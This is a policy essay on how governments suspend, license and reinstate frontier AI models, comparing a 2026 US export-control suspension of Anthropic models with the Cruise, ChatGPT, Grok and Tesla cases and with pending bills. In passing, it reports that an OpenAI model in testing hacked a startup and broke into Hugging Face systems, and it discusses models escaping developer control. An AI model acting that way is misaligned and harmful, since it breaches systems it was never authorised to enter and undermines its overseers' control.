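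Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. After the service returned, Moussouris complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" were hampering the people who defend computer systems. Neither the government nor Anthropic has much reason to count these wrongly blocked requests, because blame for a successful attack would be much worse for them than complaints from programmers.

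Lutnick reserved the right to require a license again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", which in effect put Anthropic on probation. Eric Gordon's probation order was public and stated his conditions, but the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments were still secret in mid-July, according to Spencer Fane. Without those terms, nobody outside the government and the company can tell whether Anthropic has complied or whether a second suspension would be justified.

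### OpenAI holds back a release

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. It had planned to open the model to everyone. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. He also wrote that the process was not quite what OpenAI considered optimal (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on July 8.

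This looks like general deterrence. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen what happened to a competitor that declined a similar request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it was already discussing its release plans with officials, and President Trump's order of June 2 had invited developers to share models up to 30 days before release. Still, the threat probably mattered, because before June 12 developers knew of no penalty for refusing such a request.

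The same threat may make people less willing to report problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Fortune that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Amazon's researchers tested a powerful model and their company passed on the result, as a regulator would want. If reporting a result can take a partner's product off the market overnight, the next company may prefer to tell only the developer.

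Clearance for release also covers only part of what a developer does. In the week of July 20, an OpenAI model still in testing hacked a technology startup, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Restricting when customers could use the model would not have prevented the hack.

### How it differed from suspending a doctor

The June order did the job of an emergency suspension, so the fairest comparison is with the emergency powers of a medical board.

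| | Emergency suspension of an Ohio doctor | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Can come before a hearing, under a power that doctors know about | About 90 minutes by Anthropic's account, under a power never used before |
| Stated grounds | Clear and convincing evidence of a violation, and danger of immediate and serious harm | Possible use by foreign military intelligence, with no details of how |
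| Hearing | Normally within 15 days, if the doctor asks for one | None; private negotiations |
| Standard for return | The board's final decision, with any conditions in writing | None published beforehand |
| Later monitoring | Conditions fitted to the misconduct | Commitments whose detailed terms are secret |
| What stops | All of the doctor's practice | Two models |

The lack of warning is the smallest of these problems, since emergency suspensions of doctors can be just as sudden. But Ohio doctors can read the rules in advance. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain which military uses the models made possible, and that the public could read his letter only because Bloomberg published it on June 16.

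Anthropic's one formal route was to apply for export licenses. That might work for a company selling machine tools to a few foreign buyers, but hardly for a service with hundreds of millions of users. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had used and what it would take to restore access, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). An ordinary licensing law would have made both questions unnecessary.

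Anthropic got its models back in 19 days, whereas a suspended Ohio doctor can wait months for the board's decision. Anthropic could send senior staff to Washington every day, and many people wanted its product back. Nolan quotes a British member of parliament who said hospitals and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. A small developer with few customers would have lacked the same rights and had much less bargaining power.

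Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out a bad motive. The Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and some critics suspected the order was another punishment, which Sacks denied. A hearing with published reasons would have protected Anthropic from a punitive order and the government from the suspicion of issuing one.

### Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, so its suspension of the permits held by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was an ordinary licensing action. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire truck in San Francisco, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request while the DMV investigated.

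On October 2, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service, immediately and with no end date. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown officials the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The company kept its permit to test cars with a human ready to take over.

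Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. It recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other senior managers. In November 2024 it admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. By then its cars were back on the road in a few cities with human drivers on board, but it never regained its driverless permits in California. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

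General Motors blamed costs and growing competition, so the suspension was probably only part of the reason. The DMV could wait for Cruise to prove itself because a competitor, Waymo, was still carrying passengers in San Francisco. The DMV also suspended Cruise partly over honesty, which a better braking system could not have fixed, whereas Anthropic could satisfy at least part of the government's complaint by improving a filter.

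### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority can stop a company from using Italians' personal data, though it has no power to license AI. It imposed such a ban on OpenAI on March 30, 2023, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. Ten days before the ban, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, told people too little about it, and did not check users' ages.

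In April, the authority published its requirements for OpenAI, with deadlines. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and ask new users their age. It had until May 31 to submit a plan for a proper age check, which had to be working by September 30. OpenAI made the first changes, and ChatGPT returned on April 28. The public could see what the company had promised and when each part was due, which was more than the US government disclosed three years later.

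The authority continued its investigation after the service returned, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches that included lacking a legal basis for training and failing to report the data leak. OpenAI appealed. Separating the decision to restore the service from the decision on penalties worked well, since Italians did not have to go without ChatGPT for 20 months while lawyers argued about how to apply privacy law to training data.

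### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

At the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualized images. Some of the pictures were of children. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, Grok's developer, on January 3 and 8. It decided that their replies relied too heavily on users to report abuse.

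X then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after the company added safeguards. Indonesia followed on February 1, after X described its measures in a letter. Indonesia warned that it would block Grok again if the abuse continued.

In early February, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain still got Grok to make sexualized images of people, even though they told it that those people had not consented. This suggests that X had patched the service unevenly, but it does not prove that the company broke its promises in Southeast Asia, where it could have applied stricter settings. A country that can only block its own users has limited power over how a foreign company designs a product, and those users can often get around the block with software that hides their location.

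### Tesla

California's DMV also licenses companies that make and sell cars. In July 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", because drivers using these features still had to watch the road. An administrative law judge heard the case in 2025 and recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state.

The DMV accepted the recommendation in December 2025 but stayed both suspensions. It stayed the manufacturing suspension indefinitely, so Tesla's Fremont factory kept running. For the sales license, it gave Tesla 60 days to stop misusing the word "Autopilot". Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of its other system. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had corrected its marketing and that it would not suspend the license.

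A 30-day ban on sales would have been expensive for Tesla, but California could realistically have imposed it because drivers there can buy other cars. Shutting the factory would have hurt thousands of workers over a problem with advertising. The DMV therefore kept the threat of a sales ban and dropped the threat of closing the factory, as the regulator in the earlier game would have done. Compliance was easy to check because anyone could look at Tesla's website. It is much harder to tell whether drivers now watch the road more closely.

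### Speed, leverage and lasting change

| Case | From trigger to decision | Time without the service | What ended the case or restored access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 1 day | 19 days | A new filter and commitments |
| ChatGPT in Italy | 10 days | 4 weeks | Privacy and age measures |
| Grok | About 2 weeks | 12 days in Malaysia, 22 in Indonesia | New safeguards and written assurances |
| Cruise in California | 22 days | Never restored | The owner closed the business |
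| Tesla | Over 3 years | None | New marketing |

The trigger is the event or warning that prompted the authority to act, except for Tesla, where it is the DMV's formal accusation.

Regulators can stop an AI service quickly when the company runs the model itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Tesla is the only company in this section that got a full hearing before the decision, and its case took more than three years. But hearings can be fast enough for AI. Ohio can hold one for a suspended doctor within 15 days, and Anthropic's suspension lasted longer than that.

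A government's leverage depended on what the company stood to lose and whether it could leave the market. OpenAI could have abandoned Italy, but other European countries enforce the same privacy law and might have followed. X was under pressure from several governments, so Indonesia and Malaysia were not solely responsible for its changes. The US government had far more power over Anthropic because it could threaten prosecution and the company was preparing to go public. Bove points out that investors would worry about a government able to switch off the company's models at any time.

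But the government was under pressure too. Rozenshtein thought a long ban might shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and European politicians were already calling for AI systems that Washington could not switch off. A three-week suspension was credible, and it happened, but it is much less certain that the government would have kept Fable 5 off the market for a year, as California did with Cruise. Anthropic might have gotten better terms if it had been willing to wait.

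The evidence of lasting change is weak. In each case where service resumed, the company made a repair the authority could see, to a filter, a privacy notice or an image tool. Those repairs were useful, but they are little evidence of how the company will behave when it next has to choose between fixing a safety problem and launching on time. Cruise went further and replaced much of its leadership, but it closed before anyone could find out whether the new managers would run driverless taxis more safely.

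None of the restored services was suspended for more than four weeks, which is too short to observe a change in how a company makes decisions. The FAA collected eight months of data before it returned Boeing's certificates. A regulator could not reasonably keep a popular AI model offline for eight months to do the same, but it could restore the model once the immediate fault was fixed and keep the company on probation for a year, with surprise tests of later models and published results. Lutnick's letter allowed for something like this, but the public cannot tell whether it is happening.

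## Powers to suspend AI models in law and in bills

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licenses. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models. Congress never enacted it. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind and told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. When the Commerce Department wanted to stop Fable 5 a year later, it had no law written for that purpose, so it used export controls.

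### What is already in force

The European Union has the clearest power. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. It cannot switch off a model directly, but it can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion, which it might accept to keep selling a very profitable model.

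The Commission can also start with what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the developer of one of the most capable models offers commitments that would reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 93 sets no maximum length for a restriction or test for ending one.

The three American states with frontier AI laws have much weaker powers. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its own safety framework or fails to report an incident, for at most $1 million per violation. It does not let any official stop a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

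New York's legislature originally voted to ban releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed the ban and left penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also appears to rely on penalties. A state that believed a model was about to cause a disaster could therefore fine the developer for breaking reporting rules. To stop the model, it would have to try a more general power, such as a public nuisance lawsuit.

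California is still working out how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. But even good implementation can't add a power that the legislature left out.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, has since revised it, but the July text best shows how a power to suspend a model could work.

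The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

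The bill's definition of "imminent" is broader than the word suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present or impending" applies to the risk rather than the disaster, so a model that might help someone build a bioweapon in two years' time arguably qualifies today. The bill also sets no minimum probability, so it is unclear whether a 1.75% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, as in the earlier game, would be enough. A court might read the definition more narrowly, but a developer could not count on that.

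The definition also would not have settled the argument over whether Fable 5 could find software flaws that less capable models could not. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available", which favors Anthropic. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so Anthropic could not have qualified for it by pointing to rival models.

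#### What an order can cover

The secretary could stop a company from developing a model, using it internally or releasing it. This power would cover models still in testing, like the OpenAI models that broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company, in July.

The secretary's order could restrict a model for certain users or purposes, or allow it only with specified safeguards, which might have been enough for Fable 5.

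An order would also bind the company's affiliates and anyone who bought the business. Unless the order stated otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs. These rules would prevent a developer from escaping a suspension by selling the model to a competitor. The company could still work on an unrelated model, which is reasonable if the fault lies in one model but not if it lies with the managers.

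#### The June suspension under this bill

If Lutnick had used this power on June 12, he could have issued a provisional order that day, based on a preliminary view of the risk and before any technical assessment. He would normally have had to warn Anthropic first and give it a chance to fix the problem. He could have skipped the warning if there was no time, but he would have had to explain why in writing.

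Anthropic would have had until June 22 to request a hearing, and Lutnick would have had 30 days from the request to hold one and decide. Because provisional orders lapse after 45 days at most, the models could have returned unless he issued a final order, with written findings, by July 27. A final order issued that day would have lasted 90 days, until October 25. He could have renewed it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, if he made a new finding each time based on the current facts.

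This hearing would be much better than private negotiations. The secretary would have to give the company all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supported it. But the bill does not define adequate evidence, which sounds like a lower standard than the clear and convincing evidence that Ohio's medical board needs. The secretary would also choose the hearing officer and make the final decision, in effect reviewing his own order. The process could take 40 days, more than twice as long as the suspension of Fable 5 lasted. A suspended Ohio doctor normally gets a hearing within 15 days.

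No court could review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on a constitutional claim. After that, the company could sue only in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. If Lutnick had been wrong about the facts, Anthropic might have waited more than six weeks before a judge could consider the error.

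#### How an order ends

A developer would usually do better to ask the secretary to lift the order. In every order, the secretary must state the criteria for ending it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The secretary must rescind the order when the developer meets those criteria, or when the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary has 14 days to answer an application and must give reasons for refusing. If Anthropic had applied on June 12, the secretary would have had to answer by June 26.

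The bill would therefore fix one of the worst faults of the June order, which came with no published standard for the models' return.

The burden of proof also differs from that in a doctor's suspension. Carol Hayes's indefinite suspension continues if she does nothing, but an AI developer's model can return after 90 days without any action by the developer, unless the secretary makes a new finding against it. This protects developers from an order that officials have forgotten or have kept for political reasons. However, an understaffed department could let a dangerous model return by missing a deadline. Understaffing is a concern because the bill creates a new under secretary for AI security to run most of the system but authorizes no money for the office beyond developers' registration fees.

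#### Penalties and other powers

Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. If releasing a model early were worth $1 billion to a developer, the maximum penalty for a single continuing violation would take 100 days to cancel that gain. Anyone who willfully broke an order, or directed others to, could also go to prison for up to ten years. This would probably deter executives more than the fines, because shareholders could not bear the punishment for them.

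The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent a repeat of the June order only if officials cited such a risk as their reason. Lutnick's letter referred to possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a later secretary could probably still use export law by citing the same danger.

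Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but would not have to publish provisional orders, so the public might have to wait weeks to learn why a model had become unavailable.

### Licenses for the inspectors

The FRONTIER Act creates revocable licenses for the organizations that inspect developers. Large developers themselves only have to register, by filing a statement of who owns them and whom to contact. They may not develop or operate a frontier model without registering, but nobody can refuse or cancel a registration because a developer is unsafe.

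The licenses would go to independent verification organizations, which would assess developers' safety practices. A developer would have to hire one if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The organization would report to the developer and the government at least every six months. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours.

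To get a license, an organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for its assessments. The under secretary must revoke the license for any of these reasons:

- The plan is misleading or inaccurate.
- The organization departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence.
- Its methods become obsolete.
- It fails to meet its other legal duties.
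- Models it verified do not control catastrophic risk well enough.

An organization can escape the last of these if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer did not make. This exception gives organizations a strong reason to report faults, which partly offsets the influence of the developers that pay them. It may also encourage them to make very long lists of recommendations so that they have a defense whatever goes wrong. The threat of revocation is especially important because the bill protects licensed organizations from nearly all lawsuits over the disasters they fail to prevent.

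These licenses have the all-or-nothing problem that medical boards solved with probation. Revocation is compulsory after any of these findings, and the bill does not provide for suspending or reinstating an organization, although regulations might. An under secretary who thought revocation too harsh could avoid it by declining to make the finding. If there were only three or four organizations, closing one might leave developers without an inspector, much as Arthur Andersen's collapse left some large companies with few choices of auditor.

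The bill also leaves a gap between a bad report and a suspension. A developer has 14 days to describe how it will carry out the recommendations, and the organization then gives an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. Failing to respond carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill doesn't clearly penalize an inadequate plan. The government may therefore be unable to do much about a danger that is serious but not yet imminent.

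### A switch, a duty of care and a court

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to suspend AI models, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

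The department could reduce a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend it or order a complete shutdown, depending on the threat. Of all the bills, this one comes closest to Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. Companies would also have to maintain the technical means to stop a model and to cut off particular users. This may be the most useful part of the bill, because a government that wants to impose narrow orders needs companies that can carry them out. In June, Anthropic could not cut off only its foreign users. The shutdown mechanism would not work on models with open weights.

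In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The bill would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the commerce secretary could also ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions. This would move part of the burden of proof onto the company, as a license does, because a developer would have to justify its precautions if asked, even if nobody had found a fault in its model.

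Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before blocking a model. No other agency or official could suspend one. The bill's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion match the FRONTIER Act's, and the danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

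Critics said that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, also objected that evaluators could certify themselves instead of needing a license. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic called the wording that would override state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

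Bullock's objection is convincing, because the developer would choose and pay the evaluator, and the evaluator would have no license that could be revoked for careless work. The objection to the court is weaker than it looks, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. A judge would also have given Anthropic the neutral decision-maker it lacked in June. The main difficulty is that the department would need its evidence ready before it could act, and on June 12 it had a day-old warning from Amazon. A better compromise would let the secretary act immediately but end the order after two weeks unless a court approved it.

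The table compares the EU's power with the three American proposals whose terms are clearest.

| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | European Commission | Secretary of commerce | Department of Homeland Security | Federal court, on the Commerce Department's petition |
| Trigger | Breach of the Act's duties, or serious concern about large-scale risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | Risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
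| Proof | Measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | Preliminary view, then written findings; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | No standard announced | The department must persuade the court |
| Length | No limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No limit announced | Presumably set by the court |
| Route back | No set test | Criteria in each order; answer within 14 days | None announced | Presumably a request to the court |
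| Penalty for defying it | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | Up to $20 million a day | Presumably contempt of court |

### Approval before release, and bans

Two newer proposals would involve the government before anything went wrong. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organizations to examine the models. Hashim and colleagues observe that the approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

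The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards, could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight.

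An evaluator inside a company could watch the tests, whereas Eric Gordon's monitor had to rely mostly on Gordon's own notes. But evaluators who work in the same building for years may come to see problems as the company does. Resident examiners at banks have long had the same difficulty, and rotating staff would reduce it.

ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the Kill Switch Act, has proposed splitting the permission into several licenses. Its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) describes one license for operating large computing facilities, another for training powerful models, and a third for new applications that would substantially extend what an approved model can do. Separate licenses would make the threat of revocation more credible. A government unwilling to close a company whose models run in hospitals might well revoke its license to train new ones, because current customers would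 keep their service. However, a company could comply with one license while breaking the terms of another, so the regulator would need to consider its conduct under all three.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a cabinet department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Licensing would therefore not arise for the systems it covers. A ban suits a technology that nobody should build on any terms. When a company's product is useful but its safety procedures have failed, the regulator needs a way to specify what would make the product acceptable, which a ban does not provide.

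### Which proposals allow for a second chance

Only the FRONTIER Act has a clear test for reinstatement, and that test depends on the model's danger rather than the company's conduct. The secretary must lift the order when the danger has passed, even if the company hid the problem for months or ignored its own staff. Cruise lost its permits partly because it was dishonest, but under the FRONTIER Act a company's dishonesty would not by itself keep a repaired model off the market.

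None of the American proposals sets out the kind of probation doctors can face. The FRONTIER Act has some parts of it, since the secretary could allow a model to run only with certain safeguards, and the under secretary could order an extra assessment to check on repairs. But the restrictions end with the order, and a second failure would restart the process. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth and its oversight requirements could serve as conditions of probation if CAISI imposed them on a company after a failure.

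Among laws already in force, the EU AI Act comes closest to probation, because its binding commitments let a developer keep its model on the market while reducing the risk. These commitments are stronger than Anthropic's promises to Lutnick, which were made only in a letter, but they would be stronger still if the Act specified what happens to the model when a developer breaks them.

Under the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, a developer could presumably repair a rejected model and apply again, which is a different kind of second chance. The Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft mainly provide ways to stop a model. That is reasonable for an emergency law, as long as another law covers what the company does next.

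### After the midterm elections

No American bill described here had become law by early December 2026. Those that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but to enact a bill they will still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Trump has declined to authorize mandatory licensing.

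Hashim and colleagues call the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. It has lost some of its Republican support, and Trahan has revised it without Obernolte, although she is still talking to him. The July version would have overridden parts of state law, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The revised bill, like MONITOR and SAFE, leaves stronger state laws in place. It may therefore be harder to pass, because overriding state law was the bill's main appeal to companies and Republicans who want a single national rule.

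SAFE is the only one of those three with a Republican sponsor. Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy published an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate.

The separate Senate talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and the negotiators had not published a text. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles of her own in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). She will probably have more influence over the next draft than Cruz, who loses control of the committee in January. Reason magazine reported in November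 that Casar had called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

An emergency power seems the most likely part of these bills to become law, because most of them include one and it needs little preparation. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in mid-2027, the government could stop a model that summer but would have to wait until about the end of 2028 for most of the standards and inspections that would help it decide when to let the model return.

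## Legal limits on withdrawing a permission

If Congress gives officials an emergency power over AI models, the Constitution will limit how they can use it. Neither the federal government nor a state may take "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Officials usually have to give their reasons and listen to objections before they act. Companies have this protection too.

The Supreme Court held in *Bell v. Burson* (1971) that due process protects a license even if the government could have refused to grant it. Bell was a clergyman who drove to serve three rural communities in Georgia. After a girl rode her bicycle into his car, the state moved to suspend his driver's license because he had no insurance and had not deposited money to cover the claim. It refused to consider whether he was at fault. The Court reasoned that people may come to depend on a license for their living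 once they have it, so a state must normally hold a hearing before taking it away.

### What kind of hearing, and when

The Court explained how to decide what procedure is due in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three factors:

1. What the person stands to lose.
2. The risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it.
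3. The government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because the decision to end his disability benefits depended mostly on doctors' written reports, and a hearing beforehand would not have improved it much. He would also receive the missed payments if he won later.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) applied similar reasoning to an emergency suspension. New York suspended John Barchi, a licensed racehorse trainer, for 15 days without a hearing after one of his horses tested positive for a drug following a race. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, because the test gave it good grounds and the public needed to trust the races. But state law set no deadline for the hearing afterwards, so Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he had done wrong. The Court held that the Constitution required a prompt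 hearing and decision once he was suspended.

The Court has never defined "prompt" as a fixed number of days. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it accepted a process that could take 90 days for a bank president whom a grand jury had indicted. The 40 days that the FRONTIER Act allows might therefore be acceptable, although a grand jury is a more independent check than an official's own preliminary view.

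Section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code also requires a federal agency to tell a license holder in writing what the problem is, and give it a chance to comply, before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke the license. The agency can skip this step if the violation was willful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An agency could therefore start proceedings without warning against a developer that had knowingly hidden a failed safety test, but not against one that had merely filed a report late.

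The safety exception would cover most AI emergencies, so this section would mainly protect developers from suspension over lesser faults. It also protects only license holders. Congress exempted decisions under the main export control law from this section, so it did not help Anthropic in June.

### The three factors and a frontier model

A developer has a lot to lose from a suspension, including sales, customers and its reputation for reliability. Unlike Eldridge, it may never recover those losses, because the federal government rarely has to pay damages for a mistaken order. But a large company can usually survive a few weeks without one product, whereas a suspended doctor may be unable to pay rent.

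Officials run a high risk of error when they act on a first warning about a new technology. The developer knows more about its model than they do and can correct simple misunderstandings within hours. But it can also use that knowledge to explain away a real danger, so a hearing would work much better if the government had its own testers.

The third factor, the danger of delay, varies most. Suppose officials receive a warning about a model and can either suspend it now or leave it running during a two-week hearing that would settle whether the warning is right. A two-week suspension would cost the developer and its customers $300 million. If the warning is right, leaving the model running carries a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster, an expected harm of $500 million. Suspending first is worthwhile only if the warning is at least 60% likely to be right. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion,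 the expected harm rises to $10 billion, and a 3% likelihood is enough.

The example shows why weak evidence might justify an immediate suspension over a possible pandemic but not over an ordinary software flaw, although courts do not calculate like this and nobody knows the real probabilities. It also supports using narrower measures. If a $30 million filter could remove the smaller danger, imposing it immediately would be worthwhile at 6%.

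Open weights create a different kind of urgency, because a developer that learned of a coming order could publish its model's weights first, and no one could then recall them. Courts let the government freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets without warning for a similar reason, because the group could otherwise move the money.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Two courts have applied these principles to Anthropic, a frontier developer, in a dispute over government purchasing rather than a license. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal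 autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack targets by itself.

That fall, the Pentagon demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. It offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

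On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

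Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and added, "This decision is final." On March 3 he signed formal designations under two procurement laws, which shut Anthropic out of Pentagon work as a contractor or subcontractor. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

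Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in California and Washington on the same day.

#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) report that she vacated the designation, which means it no longer has legal effect.

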